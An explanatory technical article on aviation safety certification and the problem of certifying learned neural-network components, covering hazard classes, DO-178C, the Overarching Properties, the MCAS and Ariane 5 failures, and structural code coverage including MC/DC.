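# Certifying that a system is correct and free of harmful unintended behaviour

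## What safety certification asks of a system

Safety certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, and railways, medical devices, cars and nuclear plants have their own arrangements for the same purpose. The finding rests on the claims that the system does what people require of it and that nothing else it does can cause unacceptable harm. Engineers have decades of practice supporting both claims for machinery and hand-written software, but far less for components that learn their behaviour from data.

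Civil aviation has the most developed safety certification process. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and certifies the design of each aircraft type. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency does the same in Europe. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both places needs one agency to certify the design and the other to validate that certificate. Each agency makes its decision by examining evidence that the manufacturer produces.

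The central rule for the systems of large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which took its present form with the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). It requires equipment that matters for safety to perform as intended under the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. It also requires failures to be rarer the worse their effects are, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Equipment that serves only convenience has to meet a weaker requirement. A seat-back screen may fail to show films, but it must not start a fire or disturb the instruments, whether it is working or broken.

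The rule sets objectives but does not prescribe a method for meeting them. The FAA describes acceptable methods in advisory circulars, chiefly *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and a manufacturer may propose others. This freedom matters because the difficulty in certifying learned components lies mostly in the methods.

### One function, from hazard to evidence

One example of an aircraft function is showing the pilots the aircraft's attitude, meaning its pitch (nose up or down) and its roll. In cloud, they cannot judge either by looking out of the window. A typical large aircraft shows attitude on a primary display in front of each pilot and on a separate standby instrument.

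The work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, engineers go through each function and ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people on it if the function disappeared or gave wrong results. The answers form a list of failure conditions, the harmful effects that failures or mistakes can lead to. The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), its guidance on cockpit displays, gives examples for attitude:

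- Losing every attitude display, standby included, is catastrophic. Losing only the primary displays is major or hazardous, depending on the design.
- Misleading attitude on one primary display is hazardous. On both, it is catastrophic.
- Misleading attitude on one primary display together with a failed standby is also catastrophic, since the pilots may have no way to tell which display is right.

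A blank screen, in other words, is often a smaller problem than a wrong one that looks right.

The severity class then fixes two things: how rare the condition must be, and how rigorously engineers must develop whatever could cause it. The second is the design assurance level, or DAL. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan from July 2024 for admitting machine learning to certified aircraft, matches the five levels to the five severity classes. For large aircraft the whole scheme looks like this:

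| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
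| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

The probability targets are order-of-magnitude figures. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA accepts a calculated value up to about three times the target, and for minor conditions it requires no calculation. Small drones are subject to less strict rules, under which level D may be enough for a system that could cause loss of control.

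The figure of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, comes from British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, but it warns that a calculation that meets the target is not enough if experience shows that the condition can happen.

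Flight tests cannot run long enough to measure such a rate, so manufacturers use analysis to show that they meet it. To analyse the risk of a misleading attitude on both primary displays, an engineer might draw a fault tree with that failure condition at the top and, below it, every combination of part failures that could produce it. If each display channel shows a misleading attitude once in 100,000 hours and the two channels fail independently, both will do so in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the target.

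That calculation is valid only if the two channels fail independently. If they share a power supply, or run on identical processors with the same flaw, their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. FAA guidance therefore has the manufacturer look for common causes of failure, including mistakes in requirements, design and implementation as well as fire, fluid leaks and loss of power. For example, if both displays run the same program, one programming mistake can mislead both pilots.

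### Why software gets a level of rigour

Physical parts crack, corrode and short-circuit, and manufacturers can count how often. Software doesn't break in these ways. A mistake in a program is present in every copy from the day it ships, and it produces a wrong result whenever the triggering inputs arrive. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An error is a mistake, for example in requirements, design or implementation, that may cause failures but is not itself a failure.

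One could still speak of the rate at which inputs trigger a mistake in service, but that rate is hard to know in advance when nobody has found the mistake. Engineers can remove the doubt by testing every case in a simple device, but not in a complex one. A program with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years, even without accounting for anything the program remembers from earlier inputs.

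So regulators instead accept development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. A component needs more of this work if its failure could have more severe effects. For airborne software, the usual standard is DO-178C, published by the standards organisation RTCA. Developers write and review requirements, trace the code to them, test the code against them and, at the stricter levels, measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The levels range from E, which requires almost no work, to A, which requires the most work and more independent checking.

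Software that displays attitude information is level A if that information could mislead both pilots. The FAA says that if any window on a display carries level A information, the program that arranges the windows should also be level A.

DO-178C requires a set of development and verification activities in place of a demonstrated failure rate. It has no conversion from a software level to a failure rate, and completing the level A activities does not demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The case for software rests on the belief that careful people following this process leave few dangerous mistakes behind. Aviation's record gives that belief some support, but it comes from software that people wrote line by line against written requirements.

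Safety certification relies mainly on requirements, which are statements of what the aircraft or part of it must do. Engineers write them in layers for the whole aircraft, for each system, and for each item, meaning a piece of hardware or software within a system. For the attitude display, the aircraft requirement might be that the crew can always determine pitch and roll. The system requirement might be that no display keeps showing attitude information that the system has found to be wrong. The software requirement might be that the program rejects any sensor value that is out of range or too old, and draws an X across the failed display. The code that implements this requirement includes the lines that compare the value with its limits.

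Each layer is justified by the layer above, and a reviewer can check the justification by reading it. The chain can also be traced upward, so for any line of code, somebody should be able to point to the requirement it serves. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a joint study by aerospace companies, the FAA and NASA, states that existing assurance processes need explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the actual design, such as source code.

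### Neural networks, frozen and otherwise

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. The formula consists of nodes arranged in layers. Each node takes the outputs of the previous layer, a₁ to aₙ, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

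One common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a node with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and no constant computes 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0. Each part of a network is this easy to understand, but the number of parts makes the whole difficult. The small teaching example in Redman and colleagues, with three inputs, three middle layers of six nodes and two outputs, already has 102 weights. Networks that interpret camera images commonly have millions.

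A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. In supervised training, the kind that aviation has concentrated on, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as images with the runway's position marked. The program starts with arbitrary weights, runs the examples through the network and computes the loss, a score that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then uses calculus to work out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and changes the weights accordingly. It repeats this cycle many times, until the loss is low enough or stops falling.

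Machine learning produces a formula that fits the training examples and, if all has gone well, new inputs like them. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from French aerospace, rail and car engineers, that data essentially determine how such a component behaves, rather than instructions as in a classical program.

They also call machine learning fundamentally stochastic, meaning subject to chance. Training usually does involve chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples. But once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network may give the same output for the same input every time on suitable hardware, as the aviation news outlet The Air Current notes in its glossary of the subject. Randomness has little to do with why a frozen network is hard to certify; the main reason is that nobody wrote down what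 it should do for each input.

The FAA bases its plans on this difference between frozen and changing networks. It calls a component "learned" if developers train it beforehand and it stays fixed in operation, and "learning" if it keeps adjusting itself in service. Because a learned component stays fixed, the regulator can examine the same version that will fly. The manufacturer may collect data in flight and train an improved version on the ground, but the new version goes through assurance before anyone flies with it. A learning component soon differs from the version the regulator approved, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA thinks this may call for new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification, and gives such systems lower priority. Redman and colleagues also concluded in 2020 that the first machine-learning systems in commercial aviation would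 not learn in service.

### Where the chain of requirements breaks

A learned component breaks the chain of requirements even when its weights are frozen. The FAA explains in its roadmap that designers normally derive each lower-level requirement from the one above and justify it by explanation. With a learned component, they cannot complete the last steps because the trained algorithm takes the place of the lower-level requirements. Nobody derived the algorithm from the requirements above it, and nobody can show by reading it that it covers them.

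Suppose that a manufacturer wanted to use a neural network to obtain an aircraft's attitude from a forward-looking camera. The higher-level requirements would not change. The crew must know pitch and roll, and the camera system must report pitch to within, say, a degree in all weather for which the aircraft is approved. The next level of requirements would normally state how to find the horizon in an image, with rules for cloud banks and sloping terrain, but the network has a million weights in place of those rules. Engineers can still write the program that multiplies and adds the weights, and they can trace and test it by ordinary methods. Those methods would show that the computer evaluates the network correctly, but not whether the network meets the requirements for reporting attitude.

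Conventional software also contains tables of numbers, but an engineer can usually say what an entry means, such as the drag at a certain speed, and check it against a measurement. A single weight in a large network rarely has such a meaning. More diligence would not supply the missing layer of detailed requirements, because developers turn to training largely for tasks, such as recognising things in images, for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules.

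The FAA expects the two existing demands, intended function and acceptable failures, to work for learned components as they did when software was first used in aircraft. It does not conclude that the law has to change, but it finds the guidance on how to meet these demands inadequate. Its interim approach is to gain experience where mistakes would do little harm, starting with functions whose failure would be minor. In 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned components might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report issued in June 2026 on research that ran until 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

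The break also damages the safety assessment. To analyse how a part can fail, an engineer first lists the ways it can go wrong. The FAA concedes that for a learned component, the anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable at all. Stress tests of the component, followed by tests of the system and the aircraft around it, can reveal some of this behaviour but cannot supply that list. The roadmap therefore names innocuity, roughly the absence of harmful behaviour that nobody required, as the largest challenge for AI.

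## The claims to be shown: intent, correctness and innocuity

Intent, correctness and innocuity are the three Overarching Properties, which an FAA-sponsored group drew up to state what certification has to establish for any technology.

Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, counted 66 objectives at the strictest level of DO-178B, the forerunner of today's aviation software standard. Electronic hardware and whole systems have their own standards. In December 2015 the FAA invited engineers from industry and government to a workshop to look for a small set of statements underlying all of these. After two more meetings the group had its three properties, which it presented to the public in Texas in September 2016. Reactions ranged from anger to enthusiasm, according to Holloway (2019) in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, the document that defines the properties.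 Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer and member of the group, makes clear that the document is not official guidance.

*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) dates the workshop to December 2005, which is almost certainly a misprint for 2015. The same paragraph puts the follow-up meetings in April and July 2016, and the timeline in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (Holloway, 2022) gives 2015.

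Holloway explains the idea with an imaginary oracle who is never wrong. If the oracle confirms that a product has all three properties, a regulator can approve it without knowing who built it or how. Real regulators have no oracle, so they still have to examine the product's development to find out whether the properties hold.

### The wording

- Intent means that the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
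- Correctness means that, under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the defined intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact.

The group avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "verification" because people tend to ignore the written definition of a word they think they know. As a result, some of its phrases are stiff.

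Desired behaviour is the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, and it must include whatever the safety assessment identifies and whatever the regulations mandate. The defined intended behaviour records the desired behaviour, usually as a set of requirements. The implementation is the item, or set of related items, for which the manufacturer seeks approval, where an item is a piece of hardware or software with clear interfaces. Foreseeable operating conditions are all the known external circumstances and internal states of the product, including abnormal ones. Holloway thinks engineers underestimate the range of these conditions more often than they overestimate it.

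An unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment. In that assessment, engineers identify and classify failure conditions, check the architecture against the resulting safety objectives, look for common causes, add intended behaviours where necessary and show that the implementation meets the objectives. "Failure condition" has its usual aviation meaning, and Holloway stresses that an aircraft can still fail when it follows a bad specification exactly.

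These statements and definitions fix what the properties mean. The rest of the text governs only how a manufacturer may show that a product has them. Six things must exist first: the defined intended behaviour, the failure conditions, the design assurance levels assigned from them, the implementation, and records of the safety assessment and of the foreseeable operating conditions. There are also two assumptions, which need no justification: that stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour, and that performing the safety assessment lies outside the properties.

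Eight constraints apply to the demonstration:

- The manufacturer defines a process for ensuring the properties and follows it.
- It shows that the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete by means that suit the design assurance level.
- It sets criteria for judging its evidence, and the evidence meets them both piece by piece and as a whole.
- It keeps all of this evidence under version and change control.
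- If it develops the product in tiers, it defines how to show that the tiers are correct, and does so.
- The implementation is correct when it runs in the whole system or in a representative environment.
- The design, manufacturing and maintenance data allow consistent copies that stay airworthy.
- The safety assessment addresses all of the implementation.

The constraint on tiers matters a great deal for learned components. Correctness compares only the top-level record with the finished product. In 2019 Holloway conceded that nobody had a trustworthy way to make that comparison directly, except in unrealistically simple cases, so engineers work down one tier at a time. A network trained from data has hardly any tiers in between, so its developers are left with the direct comparison.

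### Intent: MCAS

A product can have some of these properties and lack another. For example, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX did what its designers had specified, but it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. According to the US accident investigators' report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a single sensor showed a high angle of attack. If the pilots trimmed against it and the reading stayed high, it acted again after five seconds.

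On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots countered it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They lowered the flaps, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, until they raised them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS acted more than 20 times. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and later to have switched it back on. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

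Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it promptly with the ordinary controls, or follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. To check the classification, it had pilots fly a simulator that reproduced the movement MCAS would cause but not a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

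During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on its movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's investigators found that the higher limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). The NTSB was told that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a revision in March 2016 and left its classification unchanged. But the Indonesian investigators, as quoted by AirlineRatings, concluded that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations.

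The repairs changed what MCAS was supposed to do, which shows why this was a failure of intent. The FAA (2020) reports that Boeing changed the control laws so that MCAS uses both sensors, acts once per high reading and stops while the pilots can still control pitch.

Desired behaviour includes what the regulations mandate, so Boeing's requirements could fall short on intent even if they faithfully recorded what its safety assessment called for. A rule already in force required that pilots be able to initially counter such a system's failures without exceptional skill or strength. A specification that let one bad sensor push the nose down repeatedly is hard to reconcile with that rule. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the international panel of the Joint Authorities Technical Review drew the broader lesson that rules cannot foresee every scenario in a complex system, so complying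 with all of them does not necessarily make it safe.

### Correctness: a coding error

Suppose the attitude display's requirements include rejecting any sensor value more than 200 milliseconds old, but a programmer types 2,000 as the limit. The requirement is right and the program contains nothing superfluous, but the display can show attitude that is two seconds out of date. A single test with a value 500 milliseconds old would expose the mistake.

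The 737 MAX also had a failure of this kind. Boeing intended every aircraft to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The FAA found that the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator, and Boeing had to revise the display software. The mistake may have been in the code or in an intermediate specification, but either way the product did not do what the original design called for.

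### Innocuity: Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence, on 4 June 1996, because of a calculation it did not need. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two identical units that measured the rocket's attitude and motion, one active and one on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

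Before launch, this software aligned each unit by working out which way was down and which way was north, assuming the rocket was standing still. On Ariane 4, the alignment continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so the ground crew could resume the countdown quickly if they halted it in its last seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so the two rockets would have software in common. The alignment therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless.

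Counting from the command to ignite the main engine, the failure went as follows:

- Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a related number in the alignment calculation grew far larger than anyone had expected.
- At 36.7 seconds the standby unit tried to convert this number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification demanded.
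- About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed in the same way. It sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
- The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and began to break up at 39 seconds.

The engineers identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory.

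Holloway gives two reasons why a product may contain things its stakeholders never asked for. It may reuse older items, or it may have derived requirements, which come from design decisions instead of from refining a higher requirement. The alignment function is a clear case of reuse. The inquiry board recommended switching it off after lift-off and, more generally, running no function in flight "unless it is needed".

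But flight 501 also involved failures of intent. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the same specification required the fatal shutdown. Alignment after lift-off was superfluous to what Ariane 5 needed, but if the units' inherited requirements are the record, it was still a required function and innocuity does not apply to it. So the property a failure falls under can depend on which document counts as the record.

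### How much is left to innocuity

Let R(x) be the set of outputs that the requirements allow for an input x, and let f(x) be the product's output. Correctness requires that f(x) belong to R(x) for every x within the foreseeable conditions. If the requirements allow exactly one output for each input, as a complete table of answers does, a correct product must give that output. Innocuity then covers only what remains, such as dormant code, side effects and unforeseen inputs. Such a table also makes it possible to attempt a mathematical proof that a network agrees with it.

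Few learned components have requirements like that. Some requirements do not cover every input, and others allow many different outputs. In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, Daw, Beecher and colleagues worked on a drone whose collision avoidance relies on an on-board model of its own motion. No requirement specifies the model's intermediate values. They compare this to machine learning, where engineers often want safely bounded responses and do not care about the details in between.

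Requirements can also be statistical. Suppose a camera network must report pitch to within one degree in 99.9 per cent of images. At ten images a second, it can meet this requirement and still be off by more than one degree 36 times an hour. The requirement does not limit the size of these errors or prevent them from all occurring within four seconds of a single landing, which would be much worse for the pilots than isolated errors. Unless further requirements cover the size and timing of errors, the innocuity claim must cover them.

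Innocuity is hard to apply to a neural network because it concerns "any part of the implementation". In the Ariane software, an engineer could identify the superfluous function and switch it off. In a network, the same weights produce the right pitch for 999 images and the wrong pitch for the next, so there is no separate part to examine. Daw, Beecher and colleagues paraphrase innocuity as the safety of unintended behaviour. This is probably the only reading that makes the property useful for a network, but it goes further than the 2019 text.

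Innocuity also permits unintended behaviour, as long as that behaviour compromises nothing in the safety assessment. This is sensible, since nobody could show that a large network does nothing beyond its requirements. But innocuity then depends on the quality of the assessment. If engineers overlooked a hazard, behaviour that leads to it may not contradict anything they wrote down. Rushby points out that systematic techniques can suggest hazards but that there seems to be no way to prove the list complete.

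Holloway calls the sufficiency of the three properties an assumption. He reports that supporters had challenged doubters since 2016 to describe a product that has all three properties but should not fly, and that nobody had done so by 2019. One candidate is a product whose makers recorded and implemented everything their safety assessment called for, but whose assessment missed a hazard. A defender could answer that an assessment with such a gap does not meet the definition, which requires engineers to show that the implementation meets the safety objectives. That answer may save the claim of sufficiency, but only by moving much of the difficulty into the safety assessment, which the three properties presuppose.

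### Rival definitions of unintended behaviour

Engineers disagree on what "unintended" means. At technical meetings with industry, the FAA tied it to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a component is meant to work. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a model's output is intended behaviour if the input lies inside the domain and unintended if it lies outside. In reports for the FAA, engineers at GE instead count any behaviour that can contribute to a failure condition as unintended.

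Suppose that on a clear day, well inside its domain, the camera network reports a pitch of 12 degrees when the true value is 3. The definitions sort this error differently, and they also disagree about a right answer in fog for which nobody designed the network:

| What counts as unintended | Wrong answer on a clear day | Right answer outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever no requirement calls for (Holloway's innocuity, applied to behaviour) | A failure of correctness if a requirement forbids it; otherwise unintended | Unintended, if the requirements stop at the edge of the domain |
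| Output for an input outside the domain (FAA meetings) | Intended | Unintended |
| Anything that can contribute to a failure condition (GE) | Unintended, if it could mislead the pilots | Not unintended |

The FAA's definition oddly counts a reading that is nine degrees off as "intended", but the FAA deals with such errors under separate headings, including the model's precision, its expected error and the level of confidence in its output. The definition is also practical because engineers can classify an input without knowing the right answer.

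GE's definition comes closest to what a passenger would worry about. It covers the wrong reading regardless of the input or what the requirements allow. However, it depends on a complete list of failure conditions, and it makes correctness and innocuity harder to separate, since an ordinary coding mistake counts as unintended behaviour if it can do harm.

A manufacturer could mix the definitions by adopting innocuity as its goal but taking "unintended" in the FAA's sense. It might then show only that the network is safe outside its domain. The clear-day error would come under a statistical requirement that tolerates some errors, and nobody would have examined what those errors can do. Daw and Holloway divide the work similarly, putting the required performance on unseen inputs under intent, the tests of that performance under correctness, and safety beyond the tested bounds under innocuity.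 This division works only if the safety assessment traces the effects of the tolerated errors on the aircraft, as it would for failures of a physical part.

### Kelly's "4+1" principles

Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments, stated similar demands in terms of hazards. Rushby summarises his "4+1" principles for software:

1. The software's safety requirements address its contribution to system hazards.
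2. Developers maintain the intent of these requirements throughout development.
3. They identify and mitigate new hazards.
4. The running code satisfies the safety requirements.

The "+1" is that developers must establish all this with a confidence that matches the software's contribution to risk, which serves the same purpose as the design assurance levels. The first principle resembles intent, limited to safety, and the second and fourth together resemble correctness. The third is closest to innocuity but is broader. It also covers new hazards created by required functions, which would include the repeated activations of MCAS, whereas innocuity covers only what is not required.

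Rushby also describes how aviation software meets the third principle. Developers pass their derived requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who analyse them for hazards. This works for hazards that arise from written decisions, but it cannot catch a pattern that a network has learned from its training data, because that pattern never appears as a derived requirement.

For conventional software, the weak point has been intent. Rushby stated in 2013 that the root cause of every aircraft incident due to software was flawed requirements, never faulty implementation. One of his examples is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in February 2005, near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London, when some of its fuel tanks were critically low. Both of its fuel computers had faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not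 send its output. The backups stayed off because the computers had not both reported failure. Rushby calls this software correct but imperfect.

### The objection that the properties are too abstract

Certification agencies have doubted whether anyone can work with statements this general. Daw, Beecher and colleagues set out to answer that doubt, but accept that it has some basis because each applicant could present its case in its own format. That would slow examiners down and lead them to inconsistent verdicts.

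The group's experience supports the objectors. It spent much of 2017 and 2018 looking for criteria to judge whether a product has the properties, or whether a development process ensures them. European case studies revealed deficiencies in both kinds. The group then turned to assurance arguments, which are structured chains of reasoning from evidence to a claim about safety. Its guide to writing and assessing them appeared in January 2022.

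In their 2025 reply, Daw and Holloway argue that the properties' abstraction is a strength because it lets them apply to technology that existing standards do not cover. They list fourteen case studies: six of conventional systems, three of software tools and five of systems with learned components. In one of the last five, which concerned a network that monitors a battery, engineers could establish innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness because they were unsure that their data were representative. Daw and Holloway also find counterparts to the properties in the standards for cars, railways and medical devices.

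The case studies show that engineers can find gaps in their evidence by organising it under the three headings. They are weaker evidence that two examiners would reach the same verdict, and Daw and Holloway do not report that a regulator approved any of the fourteen on this basis. Daw and Holloway also concede that the properties do not work as a checklist. An applicant has to negotiate with the regulator over what the objectives should be as well as how to meet them. That negotiation is unavoidable when nobody has agreed objectives for a technology, but the properties give neither side a measure of how much evidence is enough.

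Daw, Beecher and colleagues suggest a compromise in which manufacturers would keep using DO-178C wherever it works and argue from the properties only for the parts it serves badly. Regulators could also approve a library of argument patterns, so that examiners would not face an entirely new kind of argument with every application.

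## Tracing and code coverage

Engineers have an established way of supporting claims of innocuity for ordinary airborne software. Under DO-178C, they trace every piece of the program to a requirement, test the program against its requirements, and then look for code that the tests never ran. These steps tend to reveal code that nobody asked for, because it either traces to no requirement or is not run by any test.

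The method relies on unwanted behaviour having an identifiable location. Cofer, an engineer who sat on the committee that wrote DO-178C, points out in the talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that current practice associates unintended behaviour with an identifiable feature, such as particular lines of code.

### Tracing and derived requirements

Developers record links between each requirement, the requirements below it, the code and the tests. A reviewer can follow these links downward to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and upward to find code that serves no requirement.

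In the attitude display example, the requirement to reject sensor values more than 200 milliseconds old is linked to the lines that check the age and to a test that supplies an old value. A reviewer might also find a routine that averages the pitch over the last second and isn't linked to any requirement. Perhaps the programmer added it because the raw reading jittered. The averaging makes the display lag behind the aircraft's actual pitch, even though the routine looks harmless.

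Additions like this are normal, and developers record them as derived requirements. For the averaging, they would write a requirement, give the reason for it, test it and send it back to the people responsible for the whole system. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, explains that these people include those doing the safety assessment, and tells the engineers to look for evidence of an explicit reply.

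The programmer knows why the averaging is there but may not know how a late pitch reading affects a pilot flying in cloud, so safety engineers need to assess it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C and finds that it draws a conclusion about safety from premises that concern only correctness. In general that inference is invalid. It works in aviation only if the requirements eventually include everything that safety demands, which a separate safety assessment has to ensure. If the programmer adds the averaging without recording it, the safety engineers cannot assess it.

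### Testing first, measuring afterwards

Testers derive both their test cases, including those with abnormal inputs, and the expected results from the requirements. Reviewers check that every requirement has adequate tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for DO-178B, explains that this is not enough because the requirements may omit some of what the code does or describe it too coarsely. Tests based on them cannot confirm that the code contains nothing beyond what the requirements describe.

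Developers therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. A tool typically adds probes to the program and records which parts run. Any tests added to reach the remaining code must also come from the requirements. A tester who writes them from the code instead tends to accept whatever the program outputs as correct, and will never notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

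When the tests miss a piece of code, developers have to find out why. NASA lists four explanations in its software handbook, and Rapita Systems, a company that sells coverage tools, gives matching actions:

| Explanation | Example in the attitude display | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Nobody tried a sensor value that was too old | Write a test from the existing requirement |
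| Missing requirement | The code handles a sensor that restarts in flight, which no requirement mentions | Write the requirement and its tests, and send it to the safety assessment if it is derived |
| Dead code | A routine remains from an earlier display and nothing needs it | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | The program contains screens for another aircraft model | Keep it, but make sure nobody can enable it on this model |

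NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* treats dead code as a remaining risk even when people believe it is unreachable, because it might run by accident. Deactivated code can stay because it has a use in some other configuration. Johnson's *Software Development*, a set of teaching slides on DO-178B, lists the means of keeping deactivated code disabled among the required contents of a design description.

Tracing and coverage catch different problems. The averaging routine runs every time the display updates, so even the first test covers it. Only tracing would expose it, by showing that it isn't linked to a requirement.

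### Three measures of coverage

DO-178C has three main measures of structural coverage, and the stricter ones apply where failure would be worse. Their definitions refer to conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, and a decision is a true-or-false expression built from one or more conditions.

Suppose the display must draw an X across the attitude picture when (A and B) or C is true, where

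- A means that the program has rejected the main sensor's value,
- B means that it has rejected the backup sensor's value, and
- C means that the display has failed its self-test.

| Measure | What the tests must achieve | Fewest tests for this decision | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every statement runs at least once | 1 | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Every decision comes out both true and false, and every entry and exit point of the program is used | 2 | A, B |
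| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | As for decision coverage, and every condition takes both values and independently affects its decision's outcome | 4 | A |
| Multiple condition coverage | Every combination of conditions occurs | 8 | Not required |

Statement coverage is weak because a test can run a line without exposing an error in it. If one line computes a decision from A, B and C, a single test with A and B true and C false will cover that line. The result is correctly "true", but it would also be "true" if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

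Adding a test in which only B is true gives decision coverage, because the decision now comes out both ways. But a program that checked A and not the other two conditions would pass both tests.

MC/DC closes this gap. To show that a condition matters, the tester finds two tests that differ in that condition alone and give different outcomes. Writing T for true and F for false, in the order A, B, C, four tests are enough:

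| Test | (A and B) or C | Display draws the X |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | Yes |
| FTF | False | No |
| TFF | False | No |
| TFT | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF isolate A, since nothing else changes between them. TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C.

A decision with n separate conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2ⁿ for every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report a 1995 count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne units. Four fifths had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 separate conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC may need only 37 tests. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey found the requirement difficult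 and its cost exorbitant.

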